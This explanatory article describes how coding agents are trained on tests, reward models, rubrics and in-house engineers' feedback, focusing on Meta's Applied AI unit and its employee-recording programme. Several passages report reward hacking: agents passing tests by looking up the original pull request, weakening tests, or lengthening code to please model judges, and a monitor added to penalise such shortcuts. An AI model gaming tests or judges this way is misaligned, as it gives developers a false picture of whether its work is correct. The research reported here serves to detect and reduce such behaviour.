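# Using In-House Software Engineers as Feedback Sources for Training Coding Agents

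## How coding agents are trained, and where human judgement enters

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps. It combines a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, with ordinary software that lets the model search a project, open files and run programs. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a system that decides for itself what to look up, what to change and how to check the effect. Companies that build coding agents increasingly train them on the work and judgements of their own software engineers. These in-house engineers write tasks and tests, grade the agent's code, review its changes and leave records of how they used it.

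Software teams reviewed code long before there were coding agents. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a note on its purpose. In code review, colleagues, or the maintainers of an open-source project, read the request and either merge the change into the project or ask for revisions. They may ask for revisions over anything from a bug to a badly chosen name. A coding agent's finished work is usually also a proposed change, and programmers call the set of edits a patch.

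### One step of training

A model trained only on existing code does not yet make a good agent, so developers add a phase of reinforcement learning. In this phase, the model acts, receives a score (the reward signal) and shifts towards whatever scored well. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes one step of this phase for the model behind the agent in the Cursor code editor. The training program picks a problem, has the agent attempt it several times and scores each attempt. It then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

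An attempt's score matters only relative to the rest of its group. Suppose the agent tries to fix a bug four times and two of the fixes work. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.5. The update uses each attempt's reward minus that average, which is +0.5 for the two that worked and −0.5 for the others. If all four work, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

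Some methods also divide these distances by the group's standard deviation. Cursor's researchers left that step out because it magnifies small differences. For example, if four attempts all solve the task but one loses 0.02 for untidy comments, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. After the division, the untidy attempt is at −1.73 and the others are at +0.58. A group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, in which one attempt failed outright, gives the same figures, so the training would penalise untidy comments as heavily as a failed attempt.

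### Where the score comes from

The most common source of feedback is a set of tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. *SWE-World* (2026) divides them into the usual two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the reported problem and must go from failing to passing, while pass-to-pass tests cover behaviour that already worked and must keep passing. Developers can make tasks with these tests in bulk from old pull requests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes how it does this. A program splits a merged pull request into the fix and the tests that came with it, and returns the project to its state before the fix. It then confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and its reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

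A reward model works from human opinion instead. People look at two attempts at the same task and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a second neural network that reads an attempt and puts out a single number, its reward r. The standard link between those numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

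The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If patch A has a reward of 2 and patch B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the rewards, developers start with people's choices and search for the rewards that make those choices most probable. If three engineers in four prefer A, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

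The formula assumes that each choice is a noisy reading of one shared scale of quality. If half the engineers prefer short code and half prefer explicit code, the fitted difference between a short patch and an explicit one comes out near zero, even though every engineer has a preference. Some reward models for coding don't rely on opinion. The one in *SWE-RM* (2025) predicts whether a finished attempt resolves the task, which makes it a convenient substitute for tests.

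The third source is a rubric, a written list of criteria against which someone, or more often a language model, grades the code. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, give each criterion a weight w of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). A judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the score is the weighted share that the patch meets:

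S = Σ w·s / Σ w

A must-have criterion is worth 3 points, an important one 2 and a nice-to-have 1, so a patch that meets one must-have and one nice-to-have criterion but misses an important one scores (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1), or 0.67. The criteria cover whether the edits stay small and local, whether the patch does what the request asked, whether the agent cheated (by weakening a test, for instance) and whether the code is likely to run as intended.

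*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 and groups rewards by what they are based on. One group comes from tests, compilers and other tools that give a fixed answer. Another comes from reward models and model judges, which are learned evaluators whose standards can drift. A further group scores a patch by its similarity to a known good answer, which is easy to compute but penalizes valid solutions that look different. Test-based rewards are the most common in the papers, while preference-based rewards are growing fastest. The survey recommends keeping tests as the main signal and never adding signals together in a way that lets a good style score make up for failed tests. One system it cites applies its preference reward only to code that has already passed the tests.

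### Why passing the tests is not enough

Developers need feedback beyond tests partly because tests miss problems that code reviewers catch. The research organisation METR compared tests with code review in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models without knowing which came from a machine. Roughly half of the requests that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR corrected for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the figure is weak evidence of what current agents can do, though it is still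 good evidence of what the tests missed.

People also write the tests, and those tests can be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench whose 731 public tasks also come from project histories. Five experienced engineers examined each suspect task, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken. Some tests required details that the task description did not mention, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix passed. OpenAI's explanation is that the original programmers wrote their tests to validate one particular change, after long discussion with colleagues, and did not intend them as a neutral standard for every possible solution. An earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, examined problems that models often failed and found that at least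 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Because it examined only those problems, its rate does not apply to the full set. Both audits covered benchmarks, which are for comparing models, but training tasks are made from the same kind of raw material. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose tests required a typo in the output, and others whose instructions referred to private Slack conversations.

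Even perfect tests cannot rank two solutions that both pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Cognition, gives an example. The task was to write one helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. The maintainer wanted every line of a multi-line warning to go through the helper, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and the rest straight to the error channel. Both versions print the same text today. If somebody later changes where the helper sends its output, the model's version will send the first line of each multi-line warning to the new place and the rest to the old one. A reviewer who knows the project sees this problem at once, but no test of the current output can detect it.

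A pass/fail reward also doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 passing runs and found that in 10.7% of them the agent retried blindly, repeatedly broke the code, or didn't check the result. In training, these runs earn the same reward as careful work. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that a pass/fail reward cannot favour efficiency or patch quality. And because each run is scored relative to the others in its group, an agent that passes a task nearly every time has almost nothing more to learn from it.

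### What each source gives up

*The Verification Horizon* gives the clearest explanation of why no single source of feedback is enough. The Qwen Team judges a reward by its scalability (whether developers can produce it cheaply in the amounts training needs), its faithfulness (how much of what the user wanted it reflects) and its robustness (whether it holds up as stronger and stronger agents train against it). According to the paper, most existing sources meet two of these three criteria. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture little of the user's intent. Language models acting as judges are scalable and faithful, but agents learn to exploit them. Review by human experts is faithful and robust, but there is never enough of it.

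The team has evidence for the first two verdicts. When it trained a model to build web pages using judges that only read the code and looked at screenshots, the model learned to write increasingly long code, because length raised the score. A judge that clicked through the running page did not have this weakness. Tests were less robust than commonly believed. On three benchmarks, an average of 28.6% of one model's runs passed the tests but used a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original pull request. After the team added a monitor that penalised such behaviour during training, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of runs that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40% to 61%. However, the same monitor set the penalty and counted the shortcuts, so a shortcut it did not recognise would not be counted as one in either figure.

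A modest training run of 10,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each, requires 80,000 verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict, reviewing them all would take one engineer more than seven years. Automated rubrics are much cheaper. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) reports a median cost of 25 cents to have a model write the rubric for a task and half a cent to grade each patch. About 83% of the time, a patch that passed the tests scored higher than one for the same task that failed them. Developers therefore use their engineers' time where it has the most effect, and use a program to extend the results to many more attempts.

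The Qwen Team offers no experiment to support the third verdict, that expert review is faithful and robust. The team also remarks that, before they had a rubric, its human graders tended to favour web pages that looked impressive but did not work, which counts against the verdict.

### How people's judgement gets into the score

Human judgement shapes every reward in a training run, even when nobody grades the model's attempts. People choose which problems to set, and they write either the tests or the code from which a model derives them. For FrontierCode, more than twenty maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task. They decided which criteria should block a merge and how to weight the others, then tried to cheat their own grading with deliberately bad solutions. Cursor's researchers watched their model during training and added rewards when they disliked its behaviour,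 for example when it began to leave long trains of thought in code comments.

Human judgement still enters when a model writes the rubric. In the study by Gerek and colleagues, no person set the criteria or the weights. But the researchers had tuned the rubric-writing model's instructions against the pass/fail results of SWE-bench Verified, so the rubrics reflected the standards of the programmers who wrote those tests, including their faults. Unlike an error in one person's grade, which affects a single attempt, an error in a test or a rubric affects every attempt scored with it.

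People also supply judgements without meaning to. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 working sessions, mostly of several exchanges each, between senior engineers at its own company and a coding assistant. A language model then labelled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. For example, "No, revert it" is a rejection, while moving on to the next request may count as approval. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team trained directly on the labelled passages instead of distilling the labels into a reward model, which it expected the agent to exploit. The resulting model solved 28.1% of the tasks on an internal software benchmark, compared with 14.8% for a model trained on the same kind of records without the labels. This is good evidence that engineers' reactions carry information, but it does not show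 that the reactions were right or that another group's would have worked less well.

Companies can also get feedback from contractors, customers and their own employees. Contractors grade or write tasks for pay, often on code they will never have to maintain. Customers know whether they got what they wanted, but they mostly leave only usage data and have no obligation to explain it. Employees are easy to reach, can see the company's private code and often use the agent every day, but they also work for the company whose product they are judging. Companies including Meta are now using employee feedback, and the case for doing so relies on the belief that expert review is faithful and robust, and limited only by supply. How far can a company trust its own engineers' feedback when training treats each judgement as the definition of good code and pushes the agent towards it?

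## What companies collect from their own engineers

An engineer can write a test knowing that it will train an agent, or undo one of the agent's edits without thinking about training. Companies can turn both into a reward. They collect five kinds of data from their engineers: tasks with tests, explicit grades, code reviews, signals from daily use, and recordings of the screen and keyboard. Tasks and grades take the most working time, while usage signals and recordings take almost none but are much harder to interpret.

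### How each kind becomes a reward

When an engineer writes a training task, the result is a problem, a copy of the project in which to solve it, and tests for the solution. The training program can then score any number of attempts without asking the engineer again. The task also has to be of the right difficulty, since a group of attempts that all pass or all fail teaches the agent nothing. If the agent passes with probability p, the chance that a group of four contains both passes and failures is

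1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that four independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 88% when p is 0.5, but only 19% when p is 0.95 or 0.05. Task writers therefore have good reason to test their drafts on current models.

An explicit grade is either a score for one attempt or a choice among several. A score can serve directly as a reward, while choices are usually used to train a reward model. An engineer who ranks four attempts supplies six pairwise comparisons. These provide less information than six comparisons by different people, because each attempt appears in three of them and misreading one attempt can distort all three. Engineers often explain their grades in writing, and a company can turn the explanations into rubric criteria, which a model then applies to attempts that no engineer has read.

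Code review records the original patch, each comment and the line it refers to, the author's revised version, and the decision to merge or abandon the change, whether or not anyone plans to use the data for training. The simplest reward is 1 for a merged change and 0 for an abandoned one. But inside a company, reviewed changes usually get merged eventually, so the decision alone provides little information, and the revisions provide more. Developers can treat the version after a comment as preferred to the one before it, or train a model to produce the later version from the earlier one and the comment. Either way, they assume that the reviewer was right and that the author agreed, but the author may have made the revision only to get the change merged.

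Daily use produces signals such as accepted suggestions, corrected code and reverts, in which someone undoes a change. Cursor gave a worked example in 2025, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, for the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

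0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model scores best when it shows only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's data came from customers, but the same formula would work for employees. Acceptance is an imperfect signal, though, because a programmer can accept an edit for one useful line and delete the rest. A revert is stronger evidence of a problem, but it may come days later, and sometimes it happens only because plans changed.

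A recording of someone's screen and keyboard shows what they did but not whether it was right. Developers usually train on it by imitation, adjusting the model to give a higher probability to whatever the person did next. This needs no reward, but the model learns the person's mistakes along with their skill. To get a reward, developers can check the outcome, such as whether a form ended up with the right settings. They can also penalize whatever an agent did just before a person took over. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had something like this in mind in April 2026, when he told staff in a memo that agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, quotes the memo.

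### Meta's Applied AI unit

Meta assigned thousands of its employees to write tasks and grade code full-time. In March 2026 it set up an engineering unit, Applied AI, to improve its models' coding and build agents from them. Maher Saba, a former vice-president in Meta's virtual-reality division, led the unit and reported to Bosworth. According to eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models*, Saba planned one team to build the tools and another to carry out tasks, generate data and pass evaluations back to the teams developing the models.

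In April, Meta began moving "strong" software engineers into the unit, Khaleej Times reported. Late that month, product teams were ordered to give up 30–50% of their engineers, according to Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*. Meta's engineers had traditionally chosen their own teams, but The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* cites a memo from the unit's chief, seen by Reuters, which said that these transfers were not optional. Many people learned of their transfer from an unexpected email, Business Insider reported in May. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that he preferred employees to contractors because the employees were far more capable. IT之家's *强制抽调员工组建AI团队，Meta内部怨声载道* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, includes both the unexpected emails and Zuckerberg's remark.

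On 20 May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff. In the same week it moved 7,000 others into AI roles. Both steps were part of Project OT (Organization Transformation), a plan that Reuters uncovered in August. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026), summarising Reuters, reports that Meta had considered cutting some teams by as much as 60% and giving their work to AI agents. Meta had also planned a second wave of changes for November, but Zuckerberg called it off the night before the May layoffs. Meta confirmed the outline of the plan and said it included moving staff into priority areas such as producing training data. This is the strongest evidence that the unit's work was meant for training, because it comes from the company itself.

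Most of the other details come from anonymous staff, and the figures differ. In June, WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026), which relied on three current employees, put Applied AI at about 6,500 engineers and product managers. Orosz gave the same number for what he called Agent Data Optimisation (ADO), which is almost certainly the same unit under its internal name. In September, Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) said that Meta had reassigned roughly 7,000 people to the unit. That figure may be Reuters's total for all AI roles, since Meta said that it had moved people to several new teams.

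The estimate that 30–50% of engineers were moved applies only to core teams. For the whole company, Orosz estimated in June that the unit held 4,000 to 5,000 of Meta's roughly 25,000 software engineers, or 16–20%. Orosz later put the share at about 20–30% in *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave*. Thirty percent would be 7,500 engineers, more than the unit's entire reported headcount, so a figure near 20% fits the other numbers best.

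Orosz also gives the fullest account of what the unit produced. Members thought of tasks for an AI model, wrote tests to check the results, and packaged everything in a container, which bundles a project with all the software it needs to run. They then read the code that the AI wrote, often from several models, and gave feedback on it. Less often, they created a website and judged whether it looked good. One of WIRED's sources described writing puzzles to test how reliably models from Meta and other companies could solve them, and another mentioned a new set of tasks every week. The unit therefore supplied tests, grades and evaluation material, and the tests could keep scoring new attempts long after the engineers who wrote them had left. Most of the engineers Orosz spoke to found it hard to stay motivated, though one enjoyed the work and kept it interesting by varying the technologies.

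The transfers also weakened the engineers' old teams. Orosz reports that infrastructure and security teams lost 30–50% of their engineers, and that Instagram's trust and safety team lost around half its staff to the unit and the layoffs. On 30 May, attackers began taking over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to send verification codes to their own email addresses. Orosz blames AI-written code that only another AI had reviewed, and a security team too short-staffed to notice. He based this on conversations with insiders, and Meta had not published an account of the cause, so the link to the transfers is plausible but unproven. Still, a company that assigns its best engineers to label code has to account for the work they would otherwise have done.

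Meta relaxed the arrangement over the summer. The unit had started with up to 50 people per manager, according to TechCrunch's *Meta's months-old AI unit is a soul-crushing gulag*. On 12 June, Zuckerberg acknowledged in a memo that the changes had "caused distress", and Meta moved to limit the number of people reporting to each manager. Tronco reports that Meta later let some of the reassigned staff look for other jobs within the company. Others left Meta. Orosz spoke to seven senior engineers who were offered extra shares, worth between $400,000 and more than $1 million, after they resigned. One of them had worked in the labelling unit andem went to Google anyway. Such departures change who does the grading, because the engineers with the best offers elsewhere are the most able to leave.

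In September 2026 the unit was still running. According to Business Insider's four sources, as relayed by Tronco, it was asking some of its engineers whether they wanted to manage teams again. Meta had released its first coding agent, Muse Code, in beta on 5 August. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) reports that the agent runs on Muse Spark 1.2, a coding-focused update of Meta's model. The unit's purpose was to improve Meta's coding models, so some of its output probably went into that update, but the press reports do not trace any particular tasks or grades to it.

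### The Model Capability Initiative

Meta announced a second programme, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), on 21 April 2026. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' work computers, and took occasional snapshots of their screens. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it ran on a designated list of work apps and websites. The list included Gmail. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Bosworth advised worried staff not to check personal email at work. When an employee asked about opting out, he said this was impossible on a company laptop. The article adds that privacy and labour law kept the programme out of Europe.

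Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. The aim was to teach agents ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes the internal announcement as saying that models already excelled at technical skills like coding. So the programme recorded engineers but did not collect their opinions of code. The recordings would be of little use to a coding agent that works through files and text commands, but more useful to one that has to click through a web page it has just built.

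Staff objected at once. They feared the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared the resulting agents would replace them. By 3 June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*), and the number later passed 1,800. On 2 June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice-president in Meta's AI division, announced that employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request an exemption. The petitioners still wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

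Meta paused its employee mouse-tracking programme on 22 June while it investigated an engineer's discovery that people across the company could read data from it. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*).

The programme was still on hold in mid-September. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reports that Meta called it suspended rather than cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it came back. Meta is documented as having collected the recordings for training, but it has not said whether it ever trained a model on them. Stan writes that the software fed its data into Meta's models, which is consistent with the programme's purpose, but Meta has not confirmed it.

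Staff also can't easily check whether a company keeps its promises about how it will use such data. In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used internal AI systems and activity-monitoring data in a way that singled out people on medical, parental or family leave for the May layoffs. Tronco describes the case as concerning monitoring data in general and does not mention the MCI by name.

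### Learning from ordinary code review

Companies were training models on engineers' work long before Meta's transfers, and without changing anyone's job. In 2023 Petros Maniatis and Daniel Tarlow of Google described a method called DIDACT in *Large sequence models for software development activities*. Google's engineers share one very large codebase, and their tools log how each change develops, including edits, failed builds and review comments. DIDACT split this history into small steps and trained a model to predict the engineer's next action from the current state of the code and an intent, such as a reviewer's request. The model learned by imitation, with no reward for a good result, so the method relied on the engineers' usual practice being worth copying.

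One use of the method was to suggest edits in response to reviewers' comments. Alexander Frömmgen and Lera Kharatyan reported in *Resolving code review comments with ML*, also from 2023, that the system could suggest an edit for 52% of comments with its confidence threshold set so that about half of the suggested edits would be right. Code authors applied 40–50% of the suggestions they opened. The model learned by imitating old reviews, but during testing engineers could also mark a suggestion as unhelpful, and the team used these complaints to find recurring faults and filter out suggestions that had them.

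*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Manushree Vijayvergiya and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a Google system in which a model takes the reviewer's role. Google's reviewers often link to an internal style guide when they object to a piece of code, so their comments provide clean examples of a fault and the rule it breaks. AutoCommenter learned from such comments in four programming languages, and Google rolled it out to tens of thousands of developers. Its training data had few examples of rules that reviewers seldom cited.

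Meta built a similar system, MetaMateCR, before it created Applied AI. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Chandra Maddila and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected 64,000 review comments, each paired with the patch that answered it, and trained its Llama models to write the patch. In tests on past reviews, the larger model's patch exactly matched the engineer's 68% of the time, 9 percentage points more often than the patch from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In real use, engineers applied 19.7% of MetaMateCR's fixes for comments that called for a change. The two percentages measure different things, since an engineer can reject a good fix or may already have written one, but the gap is still a reason not to treat agreement with old patches as a measure of how useful a model will be.

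Maddila's team also ran a randomised trial to test whether the suggestions disrupted code review. Reviewers who saw the AI's patches took over 5% longer to finish, but the delay disappeared when the team showed the patches only to the engineer who wrote the change.

These systems answered one comment at a time and, unlike a coding agent, did not work through a project over many steps. The clearest later example of training a coding agent on employees' reactions is the Qwen Team's work with engineers' sessions at Alibaba.

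### Feedback that only compares models

Companies also use their engineers' work to compare models, without training on it. Cursor announced a benchmark of this kind, now called CursorBench, in October 2025 along with its first Composer model. It consists of real requests that Cursor's engineers and researchers had made to the agent, together with solutions selected by hand. It measures whether the agent's code is correct and whether it fits the project's existing structure and practices. For later versions, Cursor took code that its engineers had kept and traced it to the request that produced it. This is an efficient way to find realistic tasks with a known good answer, but it favours requests that ended well, because an engineer who gave up on the agent and dropped the idea left no finished code to trace.

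A benchmark can influence an agent even if none of its tasks are used in training. Suppose Cursor has ten candidate models that work equally well, and its engineers' solutions tend to be short. If the benchmark slightly favors short code, Cursor will tend to release the candidate that writes the shortest code. This effect is weaker than a reward's, because Cursor can only choose among the candidates it already has, whereas training can keep pushing a model towards shorter code.

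Anthropic and OpenAI have their staff use their coding agents before and after release, a practice known as dogfooding. Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, from December 2025, used a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and internal usage records from its agent, Claude Code, to study how people's jobs were changing. This shows that the company collected and analyzed the data, but not that it trained models on it. The system cards that accompany Anthropic's models list data generated internally at the company among the training sources, which could mean anything from tasks that staff wrote for training to text that a model produced.

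When OpenAI introduced its Codex agent in May 2025, it said it had trained the underlying model with reinforcement learning to write code that matched human style and preferences in pull requests. It did not say whether those preferences came from employees, contractors or the maintainers of public projects.

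## The argument that employees make better judges

At a staff meeting on 30 April 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argued for using employees to train AI. He said the average intelligence of Meta's staff was "significantly higher" than that of the people a company could otherwise get for such tasks, according to a leaked recording quoted by Common Dreams (2026). A longer quotation in The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI* shows that he meant people hired through contractors. He expected that having staff build tools and solve tasks would improve Meta's coding models faster than rivals without thousands of very strong engineers could improve theirs.

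Zuckerberg was mainly talking about demonstration, in which people do good work and the model learns from it. But the engineers in Applied AI also graded the models' code, and the case for using them as graders needs four premises:

- Judging an advanced agent's code takes a skill that few people have.
- The company's engineers have more of that skill than the contractors it could hire.
- People who write good code can also recognise it in someone else's work.
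- What the company's engineers value in code is what the agent's users need.

### How scarce the skill is

For small programs that a grader can run, ordinary users do nearly as well as experts. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where visitors ask for a program, receive answers from two unnamed models, run both and vote for the better one. Two experts later rejudged 470 of these comparisons. One agreed with the voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. However, the voters included 15 volunteers recruited for their programming expertise. Running the code also helped voters a great deal. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery that looked reasonable when read, but only one gallery worked properly.

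Most of those requests were for things like web pages, games and diagrams, whose faults are often visible on the screen. An agent's change to a large project can break code in files that the grader has never opened, so experience probably matters more there.

Care matters too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared groups of people labelling texts, not code. On texts that language models tended to label the same way, subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time. Careful non-experts did about as well, and crowd workers did much worse. On texts that the models labelled differently, the experts' agreement fell to 60%, and the careful non-experts' fell by a similar amount. The comparison with experts used only 20 texts, and people can agree and be wrong, but the results suggest that a company could get some of the benefit of replacing careless graders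 with its own engineers by hiring careful graders instead.

### Hiring the skill from outside

Zuckerberg compared the average employee with the average contractor, but a company can choose contractors who are better than average. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR recruited maintainers by cold email, paid them by the hour and added a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues worked with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. These maintainers know their projects' code better than almost any employee of an AI company does.

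Agencies also supply engineers as graders. Prolific, which recruits people for research and AI training, says its programmers must currently work in the language they will grade and pass an identity check and a skills assessment, which can include live coding interviews and projects based on the client's task. It reports 764 studies aimed at programmers in twelve months, some of which involved grading complete runs by coding agents. These are Prolific's claims about its own service, and they don't show how good the grades were.

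Lighter screening lets in weaker graders. *AI-Mediated Code Comment Improvement* (2025) recruited 80 programmers through Prolific, all with computing degrees and self-reported Java experience. Some of their explanations for preferring one code comment over another were so vague or nonsensical that the researchers put them in a separate category, and some of these may have been fraudulent. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) accepted only people who made no mistakes on a qualifying test of eight pairs of programs, and checked written explanations for signs that a language model had produced them. But to pass the test, people only had to spot differences, such as which program had more comments, not judge which program was better.

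The programmers in the comments study earned $20 to $60 an hour. At those rates, the 80,000 ten-minute verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $270,000 to $800,000. Reviewing an agent's work on a large project would cost more per hour. But judging by the shares Meta reportedly offered to engineers who had resigned, a company could pay outside experts well and still spend less than it does on its own senior staff.

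Meta's average engineer is probably a better programmer than the average contractor. To decide who should grade, though, Meta would need to have employees and well-screened contractors grade the same code and then compare their grades with what later happened to the code, a comparison Zuckerberg did not offer.

### Whether writing code teaches people to judge it

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as firefighters, disagreed for years about experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition. The work must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander can learn to sense that a building is about to collapse,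 because there are usually signs and the outcome follows within minutes. A stock trader has little chance of learning to predict a share price, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, lists five things that competence depends on. Four concern the expert: knowledge, personality, mental skills and ways of making decisions. The fifth is a task with suitable characteristics, so even a brilliant and knowledgeable person may judge badly if the task is unsuitable. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may do well with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much less well with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness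 "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. A later review, Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a consensus that expertise emerges only under certain conditions.

Software engineers probably also belong on both lists. They find out within seconds that code does not compile, and within minutes that it fails a test. A bug in everyday use may take days or weeks to appear. But they may wait years to learn that a design is hard to change. By then the reviewer may have changed teams, and the project may have run late for several other reasons. Engineers may never hear about a security flaw if no one finds it, and reviewers rarely learn what would have happened if they had approved a design they turned down.

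Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, if a software team's reviewers insist that everyone use the company's own framework, code written without it will fit badly with the rest. The reviewers can then take the resulting problems as further proof that the framework is good.

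People who lack the skill to answer a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. An engineer asked whether a design will be easy to maintain may instead judge whether it looks like code she would have written. Her confidence is a poor guide to which question she answered. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform, but results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost useless. If a company gives extra weight to grades that engineers feel sure about, it may mostly be rewarding code that looks familiar.

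Full-time grading can remove even the slow feedback. When an engineer approves a colleague's change, it goes into a product, and she may hear about it if it breaks. When she grades an agent's attempt at a training task, the grade contributes to the reward, but the code is usually never used. A company could help by choosing graders who have maintained the same code for years, and by mixing in old patches whose later history it knows. After grading each old patch, the engineer would find out whether it had needed an urgent fix or a rewrite.

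A reward model trained on engineers' choices could even be more accurate than the engineers. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from their scores on a personality test. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, and the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician because it weighted the scores more consistently. But such a model only removes inconsistency. If engineers consistently prefer what is familiar, the reward model will learn that preference too.

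### House standards

Many judgements about code have no single right answer. Mokhova and colleagues collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in comments, division into parts, computational efficiency or readability. Three experts from a pool of 73 judged each pair and said which program they preferred. For a short program that generates Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the version with many comments and the other two preferred the version with few. In a separate survey, 25 professional programmers said the importance of all four qualities depended on the requirements of the company or project. An engineer's preferences may therefore reflect where she works as much as how skilled she is.

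Open-source maintainers have house standards too. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that they check whether a contribution fits the project's conventions, design and architecture as well as whether it is correct. One FrontierCode task comes from a C++ project that requires its shell tests to avoid features specific to the Bash shell and to be registered in a particular build file, which a reviewer could not know from general skill alone.

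The differences are greatest when a change affects other people's code. In *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg explain that a developer in Google's shared codebase can rename a function everywhere in a single commit without breaking any builds. *Monorepos and Forced Migrations* describes Google's One Version rule, which forbids having two versions of the same library. When a library's interface changes, all the code that uses it must change too, and Google expects whoever made the change to update that code. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* points out that when an organisation spreads its code over separate repositories, it may be technically impossible to change everything at once.

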